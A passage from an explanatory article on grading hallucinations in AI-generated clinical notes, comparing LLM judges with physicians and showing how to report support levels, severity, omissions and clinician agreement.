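| The doctor says she suspects an ulcer | Stated |
| The original conversation | Inferred |
| No ibuprofen, no family history and no breath test | Questionable |
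| A sore throat instead of stomach pain | Fabricated |
| The doctor says an endoscopy has ruled out an ulcer | Contradicted |

A strict judge would reject the second version. A judge that is too lenient would accept the third, and one that checks only medical plausibility might even accept the fourth. Clinicians who hadn't seen the intended answers would need to label the versions first, especially the third. The set should also include claims based on something a speaker mentions and then withdraws. Fox and colleagues found notes that recorded "Thumb spica applied" after a doctor had proposed that splint but immediately switched to a wrist brace. Searching for matching words would make that claim look well supported.

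### Comparing judges with physicians

The largest of these comparisons with physicians measures risk instead of inference. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, had 12 physicians grade 840 pieces of AI-written medical text, including 85 assessments and plans drawn from consultations. The researchers had told the models to add either no errors or errors of varying seriousness, up to dangerous ones. The physicians didn't know which text contained planted errors.

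Language models then graded the same text. The researchers also trained some of them with MedVAL, a method that uses synthetic errors and needs no physician labels. The two lower risk grades count as safe and the two higher ones as unsafe.

| Judge | Unsafe text caught | Safe text passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6% | 96.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B with MedVAL | 91.9% | 56.0% | 76.0% |
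| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o with MedVAL | 79.2% | 90.6% | 84.3% |

The untrained Llama model was extremely lenient, passing nearly all of both the safe and the unsafe text. Training made Llama less lenient but made GPT-4o slightly more so. The share of unsafe text that GPT-4o passed rose from 17% to about 21%, even though its accuracy barely changed.

Aali and colleagues compared GPT-4o and a single physician with the consensus of several physicians on 90 texts. They found GPT-4o non-inferior to the single physician, allowing its F1 score to be up to five points lower. This is good evidence that a model can be about as useful as one doctor at spotting risky text of this kind, though 90 texts across six tasks is a small sample.

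The physicians also agreed well with one another, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.24 among the clinicians who reviewed flagged errors in Bergman and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different coefficients. Much of the difference probably comes from the range of text, because doctors can easily separate a clean summary from one with a dangerous error planted in it, while flagged errors in ordinary notes are often matters of judgement. The 0.85 is therefore weak evidence of how well physicians would agree on a working diagnosis.

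The study labels any claim absent from the input a "fabricated claim" and any diagnosis or follow-up absent from the input an "incorrect recommendation". These categories are close to a strict rule that counts anything absent from the input as an error, so the study doesn't test the distinction between inference and fabrication. Together, the two categories made up 58% of the errors that the physicians marked. Some of those may have been sound inferences, but the physicians could show this only by choosing a low risk grade.

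### A report for one note

A report on the sample note could put the levels, severity, omissions and agreement in one table. The first columns use the reading of the note given earlier. The severity grades are also just one possible reading, and the agreement figures are made up to show how agreement among a panel of five clinicians would be reported.

| Level | Claims | Rate | Major | Moderate | Minimal | Panel votes for this label |
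|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 36 | 72% | – | – | – | 98% |
| Inferred | 3 | 6% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 80% |
| Questionable | 4 | 8% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| Fabricated | 5 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Contradicted | 2 | 4% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Omitted facts | 3 | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 80% |

The four moderate claims are the two diagnoses, the pack-year figure and the 4–8 week reassessment. The diagnoses could discourage a colleague from looking for other causes. The 4–8 week interval could delay a visit, although the same sentence of the note gives the correct interval.

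Readers can calculate whichever single rate they prefer. Under a strict rule that allows rewording, 14 of 50 claims (28%) count as hallucinations. Accepting reasonable inferences lowers the rate to 22%, and accepting questionable ones as well lowers it to 14%. If one vendor quotes 14% and another quotes 28%, the hospital can see whether both rates describe the same quality of note.

Evaluations should also list major errors individually, because a percentage can hide them. If the note had listed a sulfonamide allergy instead of the penicillin allergy, the contradiction rate would have risen only from 4% to 6%, but the patient could have received a drug he is allergic to.

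Severity grades need written definitions. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same clinical details barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, kappa between two models reached 0.66, though some of the models and details were different. A physician using the rubric gave the same grade as the models for 14 of 20 facts and was never more than one grade away. However, the physician agreed with only three of the models' seven "critical" grades.

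The three omissions are the rash that penicillin caused, the advice not to lie down after eating, and the doctor's reason for ordering a blood count (to look for anaemia). The rash is the most important, because a colleague choosing an antibiotic would want to know how serious the reaction was.

Omissions need their own check because judges that read the whole note often miss them. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge on pairs of notes that differed by one error. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% (chance is 50%) when it was a missing fact.

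Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better. A single prompt that did this caught 36.9% of notes with an omission, wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes, and cost about five cents a note. A multi-step procedure caught only 24.6% of notes with an omission, but it wrongly flagged just 2.7% of complete notes and named the missing fact. Both missed most omissions, so a person still needs to check a sample of notes against their transcripts.

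Readers can use the agreement column to judge which rates to trust. Questionable claims will probably always have the lowest agreement, as borderline content did on FaithBench, and forcing a consensus would hide the disagreement. If three clinicians call the ulcer questionable and two call it a reasonable inference, the report should give the split. One note has too few claims for a meaningful kappa, so evaluators should calculate kappa over the whole test set. They should do the same for the automatic judge's missed fabrications and false alarms, separately for each level of support.
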